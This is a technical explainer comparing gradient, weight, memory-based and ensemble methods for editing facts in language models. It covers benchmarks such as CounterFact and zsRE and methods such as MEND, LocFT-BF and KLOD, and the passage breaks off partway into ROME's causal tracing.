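# Four ways to edit a language model: gradient, weight, memory-based and ensemble editing compared

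## What a model edit is and how the four families differ

Model editing is a group of techniques for changing how a trained language model responds to chosen inputs while leaving the rest of its behaviour unchanged. It is usually used to correct a wrong or outdated fact. Retraining a large model from scratch to correct one fact would be far too expensive, and ordinary further training can disturb behaviour that should stay the same. Salehoof, Ramezani and colleagues (2025), in *A Dual-Axis Taxonomy of Knowledge Editing for LLMs*, trace the idea to a 2020 paper by Sinitsin and colleagues. Most work since then has dealt with single facts, such as who holds an office, but researchers have also tried to edit tendencies, such as producing toxic text.

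An edit starts from a request, which consists of an input and the output the model should now produce for it. For example, a request might pair the input "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" with the new output "English". Darrieux was a French actress, and a good language model completes the sentence with "French" before the edit.

The statement in this edit request is deliberately false. It comes from CounterFact, a test set of false statements. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* that a false target makes it clearer that the new answer comes from the edit and not from the original training.

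### The parts of a model that editors use

A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software that runs the model picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. Before the edit, the model assigns "French" a high probability at the end of the Darrieux sentence and "English" a low one.

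A language model passes its input through a stack of layers to produce a prediction. It represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer adds to that vector twice. The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward step then works on each token separately, multiplying its vector by one weight matrix, applying a simple non-linear function and multiplying by a second matrix. The entries of these matrices are model weights.

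Training sets the model's weights. It compares the model's prediction with the token that came next and computes the gradient, which is the direction and size of weight change that reduces the error fastest. Then it moves the weights a small step in that direction. Fine-tuning repeats this procedure on a smaller set of new examples after the main training has ended.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat the second feed-forward matrix, *W*, as a kind of lookup table. The vector *k* that enters it is the key, and the vector it returns, *v* = *Wk*, is the value. At the last token of "Danielle Darrieux", the key identifies her, and the value carries facts about her that later layers use to arrive at "French". If this picture is right, one can change the fact by changing *W* so that the same key returns a different value. Fine-tuning does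 not depend on this hypothesis, which Meng and colleagues tested by making such changes to *W*.

### The formal goal and the edit scope

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, state the goal of an edit in two parts, one for inputs that the edit should affect and one for all the others. Let $B$ be the base model, $E$ the edited model, $S$ the edit scope and $y_{\text{new}}$ the requested output. Then

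$$
\begin{aligned} E(x) &= y_{\text{new}} && \text{for every input } x \text{ in } S,\\ E(x) &= B(x) && \text{for every other input } x. \end{aligned}
$$

The edit scope *S* contains all the inputs whose answers the edit should change. It includes every way of asking for Darrieux's mother tongue. A question about Montesquieu's mother tongue is outside the scope, so the edited model should give the same answer as the base model, even if that answer is wrong.

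The formula's first line allows only one new output, which works for rewordings of the edited input but not for consequences of the edit. The answer to "Does Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue descend from Latin?" should change from yes to no, but neither line gives that result. Salehoof and colleagues include only the edited input and its paraphrases in the scope, so by their definition the model should still answer yes. The sensible reading is that the scope also includes consequences and that the right output varies with the question.

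*Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) uses the two parts of this goal to distinguish editing from plain fine-tuning, which changes weights without constraining unrelated outputs. It also distinguishes editing from machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of particular training examples.

### Four criteria, and one way of testing

Researchers judge an edit by four criteria. Three of the prompts below come from the CounterFact record for Darrieux, which Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues print in full. The Latin question is invented, because CounterFact has no portability questions.

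| Criterion | What it measures | Prompt | Wanted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability (or efficacy) | How often the edited model gives the new output on the edited input itself | "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" | English |
| Generalisation | How often it gives the new output on rewordings of that input | "Danielle Darrieux spoke the language" | English |
| Portability | How often it draws the right consequences of the new fact in other questions | "Does Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue descend from Latin?" | No |
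| Locality (or specificity) | How far behaviour outside the edit scope stays as it was | "Michel Rocard is a native speaker of" | French, as before |

Yao and colleagues introduced portability because the rewordings in earlier tests often differed from the original by only a few words. In one of their examples, the edit changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to the University of Michigan, and the model should then place his student years in Ann Arbor instead of Dublin. They also tried replacing the subject's name with an alias and asking the question in reverse. Reversal works only for one-to-one relations, such as marriage. It wouldn't work for the Darrieux edit, because millions of people have English as their mother tongue.

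The criteria are less clearly separated than they appear in the table. *Knowledge Graph Enhanced Large Language Model Editing* (2024) presents "Where Danielle Darrieux is from, people speak the language of" as a paraphrase of the edited prompt. Strictly, that sentence is about the people of her home region, so it falls between a paraphrase and a consequence of the edit.

Her birthplace is harder still. *SWEA* (2024) shows how GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, completes "Danielle Darrieux was born in" after various editors have made the change. The answer is London with MEMIT, which rewrites weight matrices, and France with GRACE, which keeps corrections in a separate store. With ROME, another weight editor, the model outputs a string of broken characters.

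Gibberish is a failure, but London and France are both defensible. A person can be born in France and grow up speaking English. One of the locality tests in Yao and colleagues requires the subject's other attributes to stay unchanged, so London would be an error. But text that describes Darrieux as from London would probably do better on CounterFact's consistency score, which compares text about the subject with reference texts about subjects that really have the new property. Whoever orders an edit has to decide beforehand which answer is correct in such cases.

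Scores with the same name can also be calculated differently. Yao and colleagues count an edit as reliable when the new answer is the most probable of all outputs. The CounterFact score of Meng and colleagues requires only that the new answer be more probable than the old one. Suppose an edit is meant to change "French" to "English", and the edited model gives "English" 3%, "French" 2% and "German" 40%. The edit would pass the second test and fail the first.

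Test results also depend on how the tester gets the answer from the model. Suppose the question is "What is Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue?" and the reference answer is "It is English". In free generation, the model writes the whole answer itself, including where it ends. In teacher forcing, as *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes it, the tester joins the question and the reference answer into one input, and the model predicts each token of the answer in a single pass. The model therefore predicts the third word from the correct words "It is", whatever it would have written by itself. A model that would have begun "She grew up speaking French" gets the first word wrong but can still get the other two right. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) partly blame teacher forcing for the gap between published success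 rates and real ones.

### zsRE and CounterFact

Much of the evidence on editing facts comes from two test sets. The older, zsRE, consists of questions and answers that Levy and colleagues published in 2017 for a different purpose. Its reworded questions come from back-translation, which means translating a question into another language and back. To test locality, researchers usually add unrelated questions from another collection.

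Unrelated questions are a weak check for an edit's side effects, because an edit to one fact seldom affects a randomly chosen fact. It is much more likely to affect facts about similar subjects. Meng and colleagues measured accuracy on unrelated questions with GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights. The base model scored 24.2%, and after edits by seven methods the scores were all between 23.2% and 24.9%.

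This is why Meng and colleagues built CounterFact. It has 21,919 records, each with one false statement to insert, typically two paraphrases and ten "neighbourhood" prompts. The paraphrases start with an irrelevant sentence, to check that the edit survives a change of context. The neighbourhood prompts are about other subjects for whom the old answer is true. In the Darrieux record, these are French speakers such as Léon Blum, Montesquieu and François Bayrou, whom the model might call English speakers too after a clumsy edit. Plain fine-tuning of GPT-2 XL had looked harmless on zsRE, but on CounterFact it cut the share of neighbourhood prompts on which the model preferred the true answer from 78.1% to 40.4%.

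The false statements also make the test harder. Earlier tests often used target answers to which the model already gave a high probability, which made the editor's job too easy. CounterFact reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 22.2% of cases, and GPT-J in 16.3%, so an editor's score on CounterFact should be compared with those figures, not with zero.

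### The four labels and their faults

The names gradient, weight, memory-based and ensemble editing come from *Can LLMs be Fooled?* (Abdali, He and colleagues, 2024), a survey by Microsoft researchers of security weaknesses in language models. Some of these names are still in use; *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (Zhu, Wu and Shen, 2026), for example, divides the editors it tests into gradient-based and memory-based ones.

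The labels are useful, but the survey misapplies them in places. It classifies ROME as weight editing and MEMIT as memory-based editing, alongside SERAC, which stores its corrections outside the model. MEMIT, however, extends ROME by spreading the weight change over several layers. The "memory" in its full name, Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer, refers to the model's own weights.

Abdali and colleagues define ensemble editing as the combination of several editing techniques. The category is reasonable, but their example, EasyEdit, doesn't fit it. EasyEdit is a Python package that offers many editors through one interface, for models such as GPT-J, Llama and T5, but offering several editors isn't the same as combining them. Yang and colleagues, for example, used it to run six editors one at a time and compare them.

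IKE, an editing method that puts the new fact and some worked examples in the prompt, changes no weights, and Yao and colleagues describe it as applicable to any existing language model. The survey therefore overstates the limits of editing when it warns that editing needs access to a model's parameters and so may not be possible for models available only through a prompt.

### Sorting by what the editor acts on

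The four families differ in what the editor acts on. A gradient editor uses the training gradient to compute how the weights should change to make "English" more probable. It applies that change either directly, as in fine-tuning, or after a second network has transformed it, as in MEND. A weight editor changes the weights without training them, for example by calculating a new matrix that returns the desired value for Darrieux's key.

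Memory-based editors leave the base model's weights unchanged. They store corrections outside the model and add a gate, a component that determines whether a stored edit applies to each input. Ensemble editors combine several models or editors, for example by merging separately tuned copies of a model into one.

| Family | What changes | Access needed | What extra runs at answer time |
|---|---|---|---|
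| Gradient | Some or all weights, by a step that the gradient determines | Weights | Nothing, unless the new weights stay in a separate add-on |
| Weight | Selected weights, by direct calculation | Weights | Nothing |
| Memory-based | A store of corrections; the base weights stay fixed | Prompts only for SERAC and IKE; the model's internal vectors for GRACE | A search of the store, usually a gate, and sometimes a second model or a longer prompt |
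| Ensemble | Depends on the parts | Weights for merging models; prompts may be enough for choosing among whole models | Nothing after a merge; otherwise each model or editor in use |

Several methods share features with more than one family. ROME uses a gradient-based search to find the value that leads to "English", but the search adjusts only one vector and a formula then computes the new matrix, so ROME is a weight-editing method. Task vectors, which are the weights of a fine-tuned model minus the weights of its base model, also belong to weight editing. Fine-tuning produces the vector, but the edit itself is addition or subtraction. Adding up task vectors from several fine-tuned models is also a form of ensemble editing.

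The literature disagrees most about how to classify GRACE, which attaches a list of keys and corrections to one layer inside the model. It applies a correction when the layer's input vector falls within a set distance of a stored key. Salehoof and colleagues call it "neuron-augmented", Yang and colleagues "extension based", and Zhu and colleagues memory-based. Memory-based fits best here because the original weights stay fixed and a gate controls each correction. SERAC also counts as memory-based. It answers some questions with a second, smaller model, as an ensemble might, but only when an input matches a stored edit.

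IKE resembles retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents and adds them to the prompt. Wang and colleagues count IKE as editing but exclude retrieval because it does not update the knowledge inside the model. IKE does not update that knowledge either, so a better distinction is that IKE's store holds requested changes, while a retrieval system's store holds general documents.

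Many surveys use a simpler division, as do Yao and colleagues and Salehoof and colleagues, between methods that modify the model's weights and methods that preserve them. Gradient and weight editing modify the weights, memory-based editing preserves them, and an ensemble can do either. This distinction matters more to someone who may have to withdraw an edit, because deleting an entry from a store restores the old behaviour at once, whereas undoing a change to the weights requires a saved copy of the originals or an exact record of the change. But the two-way split groups fine-tuning, MEND and ROME together, although they compute their new weights quite differently. The CounterFact scores for fine-tuning and ROME suggest that the methods also do different amounts of damage. After ROME's edits to GPT-2 XL, the model still preferred the true answer on 75.4% of neighbourhood prompts, against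 40.4% after plain fine-tuning.

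## Gradient editing by fine-tuning and learned updates

Gradient editing starts with the calculation that trained the model in the first place. For the Darrieux edit, the editor computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the new answer, "English". For an input $x$ and an answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$, the loss is

$$
L = -\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).
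$$

As in training, the editor then moves each weight matrix $W$ a small step against the gradient, $W \leftarrow W - \eta \nabla_W L$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. It repeats the calculation and the step until the model gives the new answer. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) used this procedure as a baseline in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, stopping when the new answer became the most probable or after 100 steps.

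### Why one correction spreads to other facts

The damage from this procedure follows from the form of the gradient. Let $k$ be the key at one token, $v = Wk$ its value, and $\delta$ the gradient of the loss with respect to $v$. The weight $W_{ij}$ affects only the entry $v_i$, and it does so in proportion to $k_j$. By the chain rule, therefore,

$$
\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i k_j, \qquad \text{or, for the whole matrix,} \qquad \nabla_W L = \delta k^\top .
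$$

For one token, then, the gradient is the product of a column vector and a row vector. After one step, some other input with key $k'$ gets the value

$$
(W - \eta\, \delta k^\top)\, k' = Wk' - \eta\, (k \cdot k')\, \delta .
$$

Its value has moved in the direction that favours "English", by an amount proportional to the overlap between the two keys. If Montesquieu's key resembles Darrieux's, the model becomes more likely to call him an English speaker as well. An input whose key has almost no overlap with hers barely moves. This would explain why plain fine-tuning of GPT-2 XL looked harmless on unrelated questions but did so much damage on CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts. (The formula describes one matrix and one step. Over many steps and layers the keys change too.)

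Repeated updates make the problem worse. The loss keeps falling as the probability of the new answer approaches 1, so without a stopping rule, the editor keeps changing weights long after the model answers correctly.

### The usual restraints

The simplest way to restrain fine-tuning is to change one layer and freeze the rest. Another is to cap how far any weight may move from its original value. But a small change in the weights can still cause a large change in behaviour, and Mitchell and colleagues cite experiments from 2021 in which fine-tuning on one example seriously damaged the model despite such caps.

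They therefore tried penalising changes in behaviour by adding to the loss the KL divergence between the base and edited models' predictions on unrelated text. With GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion weights, the penalty cut the rise in perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) from 0.195 to 0.026. But it also cut the edit success rate from 55% to 40%, and each edit requires a supply of unrelated text.

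A restraint that needs less computation is to calculate the loss on the answer words only, as in the formula above. Ordinary fine-tuning often includes the words of the question too, which causes further changes to the weights. Gangadhar and Stratos (2024), in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, combined the answer-only loss with extra training examples for each edit. Fine-tuning then matched or beat specialised editors at making many edits at once, and performed respectably on single edits.

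### FT-L and FT-M

Many papers include a row for "fine-tuning" in their results, and it matters a great deal which version they ran. FT-L trains the feed-forward step of one layer, caps the weight change and computes the loss on only the last token of the answer. FT-M computes the loss on the whole answer. If the new answer is "University of Michigan", FT-L trains the model to produce the end of the name given the beginning, but does not train it to begin the name.

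*Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared FT-L and FT-M on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and let the model write its own answers. With zsRE edits, FT-L's reliability was 0% and FT-M's was 75.3%. FT-M also did better in *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026), which reported 7.0% for FT-L and 48.8% for FT-M after 3,000 zsRE edits under teacher forcing. On CounterFact, both failed almost completely, at 1.4% and 0.7% respectively. FT-M can therefore fail over a long series of edits, but outperforming only FT-L is weak evidence for a new editor, because FT-L hardly works in these tests.

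### Learned updates and MEND

If the raw gradient changes too much, one can train a second network to correct it. This second network is called a hypernetwork because it outputs a change to another network's weights. An early example is KnowledgeEditor (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021). It takes the question, the old answer and the new answer, and outputs a mask to multiply the gradient by and an offset to add to it. In tests by Mitchell and colleagues, KnowledgeEditor succeeded on at least 95% of edits in two question-answering and fact-checking models with under 140 million weights, but on at most 4% in four models with 2.7 to 11 billion.

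Mitchell and colleagues proposed MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition), which takes the gradient as its input. The gradient's size makes this difficult. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the gradient has 16,777,216 entries. A single linear layer that mapped them to just two vectors of 4,096 entries would need about 137 billion weights, many times more than most of the models it might edit.

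The product form $\delta k^\top$ removes the obstacle because its two factors contain everything in the full gradient but have only 8,192 entries in total. A linear layer that maps 8,192 numbers to 8,192 numbers has about 67 million weights, and MEND needs fewer because it factors each of its own matrices into two thin ones.

The editor network first rescales $k$ and $\delta$, whose sizes can differ by several orders of magnitude, and joins them into one vector $z$. It then computes

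$$
\begin{aligned}
h &= z + \sigma\big(s_1 \odot (U_1 V_1 z + b) + o_1\big),\\
g(z) &= h + \sigma\big(s_2 \odot U_2 V_2 h + o_2\big).
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $U_1 V_1$ and $U_2 V_2$ are products of thin matrices. The scales $s$ and offsets $o$ differ from layer to layer, which lets all matrices of the same shape share one editor network. Both $U$ matrices start at zero, so at first the output equals the input and the editor begins from the ordinary gradient. With random starting values instead, edit success in a small text-generation model fell from 86% to 27%. Without the rescaling, it fell to 2%.

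The editor splits the output $g(z)$ into a new pair of vectors, $\tilde{k}$ and $\tilde{\delta}$, and changes the matrix to

$$
\tilde{W} = W - \alpha\, \tilde{\delta}\, \tilde{k}^\top ,
$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size that training sets for each layer. When the edit has several tokens, MEND transforms each token's pair separately and adds up the results.

Training the editor requires a large set of example edits. Each training step uses an edit, a reworded version of it $(x', y')$ and an unrelated input $x_{\text{loc}}$. MEND applies the edit, and then measures the edited model with the loss

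$$
L_{\text{MEND}} = -c \log p_{\tilde{W}}(y' \mid x') + \mathrm{KL}\big(p_W(\cdot \mid x_{\text{loc}}) \,\|\, p_{\tilde{W}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{loc}})\big),
$$

with $c = 0.1$. The first term is small when the edited model gives the new answer to the reworded question, so the editor trains directly for generalisation. The second is small when predictions on the unrelated input stay the same. Training changes only the editor network and leaves the base model alone. Afterwards an edit takes a single step: one pass forward to record the keys, one pass backward to record the $\delta$ vectors, and one subtraction from each matrix.

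The original tests compared MEND with fine-tuning and KnowledgeEditor. Edit success in the table is average accuracy on the edited input and its rewordings. For the GPT models, each edit was a ten-token continuation of a passage, and each "rewording" was the same passage with its beginning cut off, so this tested generalisation only mildly.

| Editor | GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion weights: success | Rise in perplexity | GPT-J, 6 billion: success | Rise in perplexity | T5-XXL, 11 billion: success |
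|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 55% | 0.195 | 80% | 0.125 | 87% |
| Fine-tuning with KL penalty | 40% | 0.026 | 36% | 0.109 | 85% |
| KnowledgeEditor | 0% | 0.137 | 1% | 0.068 | 4% |
| MEND | 81% | 0.057 | 88% | 0.031 | 89% |

MEND's advantage was clear on the GPT models but was only two percentage points on T5-XXL, where the edits were zsRE questions. When Mitchell and colleagues applied several edits at once to a small question-answering model by adding up their weight changes, MEND's success rate fell from 98% for one edit to 78% for 75 edits and 67% for 125.

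Mitchell and colleagues report errors that the locality term did not prevent. After an edit to make Opel the maker of the Astra, the model also named Opel as the maker of the Ford F-150 and the Volkswagen Golf, though it had got both right before. It still answered correctly for the Mustang and the Jeep Wrangler. They attribute such errors to the training examples for locality, which are random questions and so are seldom closely related to the edit.

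### What happens once the weights have moved

A MEND editor is a hypernetwork trained on gradients from one fixed set of weights. Edits change the model's weights and therefore its gradients, so after some edits the same change to a matrix no longer has the same effect. Tan, Zhang and Fu (2023), in *Massive Editing for Large Language Model via Meta Learning*, describe this as overfitting to the present state of the model. The earlier remedy was to retrain the hypernetwork after a few updates, which takes a lot of compute.

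Their own method, MALMEN, avoids the problem by making thousands of edits in one update, so that the weights move only once. It keeps MEND's editor network but replaces the sum. Suppose the editor proposes a change $S_j$ for each token $j$ with key $k_j$. The intended effect on that token's value is $d_j = S_j k_j$. If one simply adds up all the changes, the token also receives $S_i k_j$ from every other token $i$, and with thousands of edits these unwanted contributions can swamp the intended one. MALMEN puts the keys into the columns of a matrix $K$ and the intended effects into the columns of $D$, and looks for a single change $S$ that comes as close as possible to all of them:

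$$
\min_S \; \|SK - D\|^2 + \lambda \|S\|^2, \qquad \text{with the solution} \qquad S^* = D K^\top (K K^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}.
$$

The $\lambda$ term keeps the change small and ensures a solution exists when there are fewer independent keys than dimensions. Weight editors such as MEMIT solve a similar problem but obtain the intended effects differently.

With 512 simultaneous zsRE edits to GPT-2, this solution gave 99.7% reliability, against 52.2% for the plain sum. On GPT-J, Tan and colleagues made 16,384 edits in 12.25 hours on one A100 graphics processor, including the time to train the hypernetwork, while MEMIT took 33.75 hours. The target answers were correct, which makes this test easier than CounterFact. MALMEN's edits also did not carry over to reversed questions, so an edit that made Paris the answer to a question about France's capital did not teach the model which country has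 Paris as its capital.

One large update is no help when corrections arrive week by week. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models*, estimate that earlier hypernetworks fail after about 100 edits in sequence. Their method, RLEdit, trains the hypernetwork on whole sequences of edits. At each step it computes the gradient from the current, already edited weights, lets the hypernetwork propose a change and applies it. It then calculates a reward, which is the negative of a loss with these parts:

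- the edit and locality terms, as in MEND, with locality always measured against the original model;
- the same terms for the last few edits, with less weight on older ones, to discourage changes that undo them;
- the squared size of the weight change.

RLEdit updates the hypernetwork only after adding up the rewards over the sequence, so the hypernetwork trains on models at many different stages of editing. The rewards are ordinary losses, which the method backpropagates through the sequence, although Li and colleagues describe this as reinforcement learning.

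In a test of 8,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, made in 400 batches of 20, RLEdit reached 89.4% reliability and 87.3% generalisation, taking 0.22 seconds per edit including training. MEND scored zero and MALMEN 9.9%. Retraining their hypernetworks as the edits proceeded helped little, as MEND stayed at zero and MALMEN rose only to 12.2%. An out-of-date hypernetwork is therefore unlikely to be the whole cause, and the earlier updates had probably damaged the model itself. However, MALMEN reached 94.6% without any retraining when it edited Gemma-2-9B on FEVER, a set of true-or-false claims.

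RLEdit does less well when the model has to write the answer unaided. In free-generation tests by Yang and colleagues, its reliability after 3,000 zsRE edits was 66.7% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 54.6% on Qwen2.5-7B and 26.1% on Mistral-7B. General ability fell sharply beyond 20,000 edits.

Wan, Lao and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation*, avoid accumulating changes by generating new weights for each question. Their method, MeG, adds one neuron to a feed-forward layer. For every fact in the edit set, fine-tuning first finds weights for this neuron that produce the new answer. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, then trains on the facts and their weights until it can generate suitable weights from the text of a question. A gate sets the neuron to zero for questions unrelated to any edit. MeG had a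 better combined score than MEMIT and MALMEN at every size from 1,024 to 10,000 edits. It resembles memory-based editing in that it has a gate and keeps the base weights fixed, but it generates corrections with a network instead of retrieving them from a store. The diffusion model must also run for about 50 steps before the language model can answer each question.

### The renewed case for fine-tuning

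Most papers treated plain fine-tuning as a weak baseline. Yang and colleagues (Yang is also the lead author of *The Mirage of Model Editing*) argue that researchers had been running it badly. Editing code usually trained on one fact until the model had memorised it, then moved to the next without returning, whereas normal fine-tuning goes through the whole set many times in small mixed batches.

Changing only the order of training, while keeping one example per step, raised FT-M's reliability on zsRE from 75.3% to 99.7% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 58.7% to 99.8% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 41.1% to 100% on Mistral-7B. With the old order, later edits had overwritten earlier ones. When 1,000 edits were divided into five groups, the Llama model ended up giving the new answer for 96% of the last group but only 51% of the first. Larger batches then reduced the harm to general ability, since averaging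 over many examples gives a steadier gradient than using a single one.

Yang and colleagues tried fine-tuning Llama-3-8B at 160 locations, five in each of its 32 layers, and the model could reliably learn the new facts at nearly all of them. The choice of layer mattered more for generalisation, which was best in early layers, and for general ability, which edits to later layers harmed least. Yang and colleagues usually recommend tuning the second feed-forward matrix of a later layer, and call the resulting method LocFT-BF.

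After 3,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, LocFT-BF had 99.0% reliability and 75.8% generalisation in free generation, and each edit took 0.27 seconds. RLEdit had the next best reliability, at 66.7%. LocFT-BF's average score on five general benchmarks, covering areas such as mathematics and translation, fell from 57.3 to 57.0. The method also scales unusually well. After 100,000 edits to Qwen2.5-72B, reliability was 99.8% and generalisation 57.6%, and the benchmark average fell from 64.8 to 62.5.

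These results have two weaknesses. LocFT-BF trains on all the edits together, so adding one requires either retraining on the accumulated set or waiting for enough new edits to form a batch. Yang and colleagues consider this practical because training is quick. The more serious weakness is that they measured average benchmark performance instead of locality. That average can miss damage to unrelated facts, since a model can do arithmetic as well as before and still answer that Montesquieu spoke English.

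Jeong and colleagues measured locality directly and found that, after 3,000 CounterFact edits with LocFT-BF, Llama-3-8B-Instruct kept only 1.9% of its earlier predictions on prompts outside the edit scope. Its general ability also fell from 62.1 to 41.9, whereas Yang and colleagues had found almost no drop with the same model, matrix and number of CounterFact edits. Different training settings may explain the discrepancy, but it suggests that the method is less stable than Yang and colleagues' paper implied.

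Jeong and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the loss. Since probabilities add up to 1, training can make "English" more likely either by raising its score or by lowering the scores of all other words, and the usual loss does not distinguish between the two. Their method, KLOD, changes the loss in three ways. It stops raising the new token's probability once it reaches a set level, normally 85%. It keeps the proportions among all other tokens as they were. It also penalises any change in the model's predictions within the question.

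Suppose the base model gives "French" 80%, "English" 4%, "German" 8% and everything else 8%. After an ideal KLOD edit, "English" has 85%. The remaining 15% is divided as before, with 12.5% for "French" and 1.25% each for "German" and everything else. In symbols, if $p$ is the probability of the new token and $q$ the distribution over the other tokens, rescaled to add up to 1, the loss at an answer token is

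$$
\max\!\left(0,\; \log\frac{0.85}{0.15} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}\right) + 0.6\; \mathrm{KL}(q_{\text{base}} \,\|\, q_{\text{edited}}).
$$

At the other positions the loss is 1.2 times the KL divergence between the two models' full predictions.

The table gives Jeong and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 3,000 edits. The first three scores are percentages measured under teacher forcing. The last is an average over five benchmarks, on which the base model averaged 62.1.

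| Test set | Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | LocFT-BF | 99.8 | 55.8 | 1.9 | 41.9 |
| CounterFact | KLOD | 99.7 | 47.4 | 44.8 | 60.8 |
| zsRE | LocFT-BF | 99.9 | 89.2 | 51.2 | 62.1 |
| zsRE | KLOD | 99.9 | 86.9 | 86.5 | 61.4 |

Most of the gain on CounterFact comes from preserving the proportions among the other tokens' probabilities. Locality fell from 44.8% to 9.2% without that term, and was 2.0% with the probability limit alone. The gain in locality is a little surprising because KLOD never trains on Montesquieu or any other neighbour. It constrains only the predictions on the edited sentence, so neighbours benefit indirectly.

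The probability limit lets the user trade locality for generalisation. Raising it from 85% to nearly 100% increased generalisation on CounterFact to 62.4% and reduced locality to 19.5%. But even at 85%, over half of the predictions outside the edit scope changed.

LocFT-BF and KLOD both train on the whole edit set at once. Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, return to edits that arrive one at a time. Their method, GLIME, adds two terms to the ordinary edit loss. One repeats a few earlier edits. The other uses pairs of better and worse replies to general requests, from a data set for training chat models. For a request $u$ with better reply $y^+$ and worse reply $y^-$, it is

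$$
-\log \sigma\big(\log p(y^+ \mid u) - \log p(y^- \mid u)\big),
$$

where $\sigma$ is now the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The pairs have nothing to do with the edited facts. They act as a brake, because a weight change that spoils the model's general writing increases this loss. GLIME also removes from each gradient the part that lies along directions important to earlier edits. If the columns of $B$ are those directions, at right angles to each other and of length 1, the gradient $G$ becomes $G(I - BB^\top)$.

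On 743 zsRE edits to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GLIME reached 67.0% reliability and 59.8% generalisation in free generation. AlphaEdit, a strong weight editor, reached 53.8% and 45.1%. Locality was poor for both, at 13.3% for GLIME and 18.7% for AlphaEdit. Jung and colleagues did not compare GLIME with LocFT-BF or KLOD, so it is unclear how much is lost by making the edits one at a time.

### When to choose a gradient editor

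Fine-tuning suits people who have access to the model's weights and can collect corrections to apply together. It needs only one question and answer per fact and a choice of layer, and each edit takes under a second of computing on a model with 7 or 8 billion weights. KLOD takes roughly twice as long because it also needs the base model's predictions, but it is the better choice when similar facts must stay unchanged. If the model should be able to use a fact in many contexts, one question provides little training material, and it may be worth fine-tuning on synthetic documents that discuss the new fact.

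Training a hypernetwork is worthwhile only if it will be used for many edits. MEND trains on tens of thousands of example edits similar to those it will make later, which takes up to a day on one graphics processor for a model with over 10 billion weights. After that, each edit takes one step. This is useful when many users each need a small change to their own copy of the same base model, because every edit then starts from the weights the hypernetwork was trained on. For a single model that accumulates edits, RLEdit is the better design, although LocFT-BF had higher reliability in every direct comparison.

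Overfitting is the main risk in all these methods, and it can occur even when reliability is perfect. On Qwen2.5-7B, LocFT-BF gave the new answer to 99.7% of CounterFact prompts but to only 11.8% when some irrelevant text came first. Yang and colleagues raised the 11.8% to 44.9% by also training on each prompt with five random openings. A large gap between teacher forcing and free generation is another warning sign. GLIME's reliability on zsRE was 91.5% with teacher forcing and 67.0% with free generation.

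The most direct check is to ask about close neighbours of the edited fact, such as other cars after the Opel edit, and see whether the model gives the new answer for them too. If the edits came in several rounds, the oldest ones also need retesting because they are the most likely to have been overwritten. Neither check would detect emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated tasks.

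## Weight editing by solving for a new matrix

A gradient step for the Darrieux edit also shifts the value for Montesquieu. To limit such side effects, weight editing calculates the new matrix that changes other keys' values as little as possible. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) solves this problem for one fact, and MEMIT and AlphaEdit solve versions of it for many facts at once.

### Choosing a token and a layer by causal tracing

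ROME changes one matrix and takes its key from one token, so the editor must first choose a layer and a token. Meng and colleagues chose them by causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a sentence such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is":

1. In the clean run, the model reads the sentence normally and predicts "French". The software saves every internal vector.
2. In the corrupted run, the software adds random noise to the input vectors for "Danielle Darrieux". The model can no longer tell whom the sentence is about, and the probability of "French" falls.
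3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the software puts back one saved vector, at one token and one layer.

The indirect effect of the restored vector is the rise in the probability of "French" from the second run to the third. A large effect means this vector carries much of the information that the noise destroyed.

Across 1,000 true statements, the noise lowered the probability GPT-2 XL gave the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. When Meng and colleagues froze the feed-forward steps at that token in their corrupted state, restoring vectors in the lowest layers no longer helped. The early vectors therefore seem to act through the feed-forward steps of the middle layers.

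Tracing feed-forward outputs usually involves restoring several neighbouring layers together, so it identifies a region of the model rather than one exact layer. Meng and colleagues checked the result by running ROME at many combinations of token and layer in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the subject's last token, and generalisation peaked at layer 18.

### The key, the value and the new matrix

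The key should identify Darrieux whatever words come before her name. ROME therefore averages the vector over several contexts:

$$
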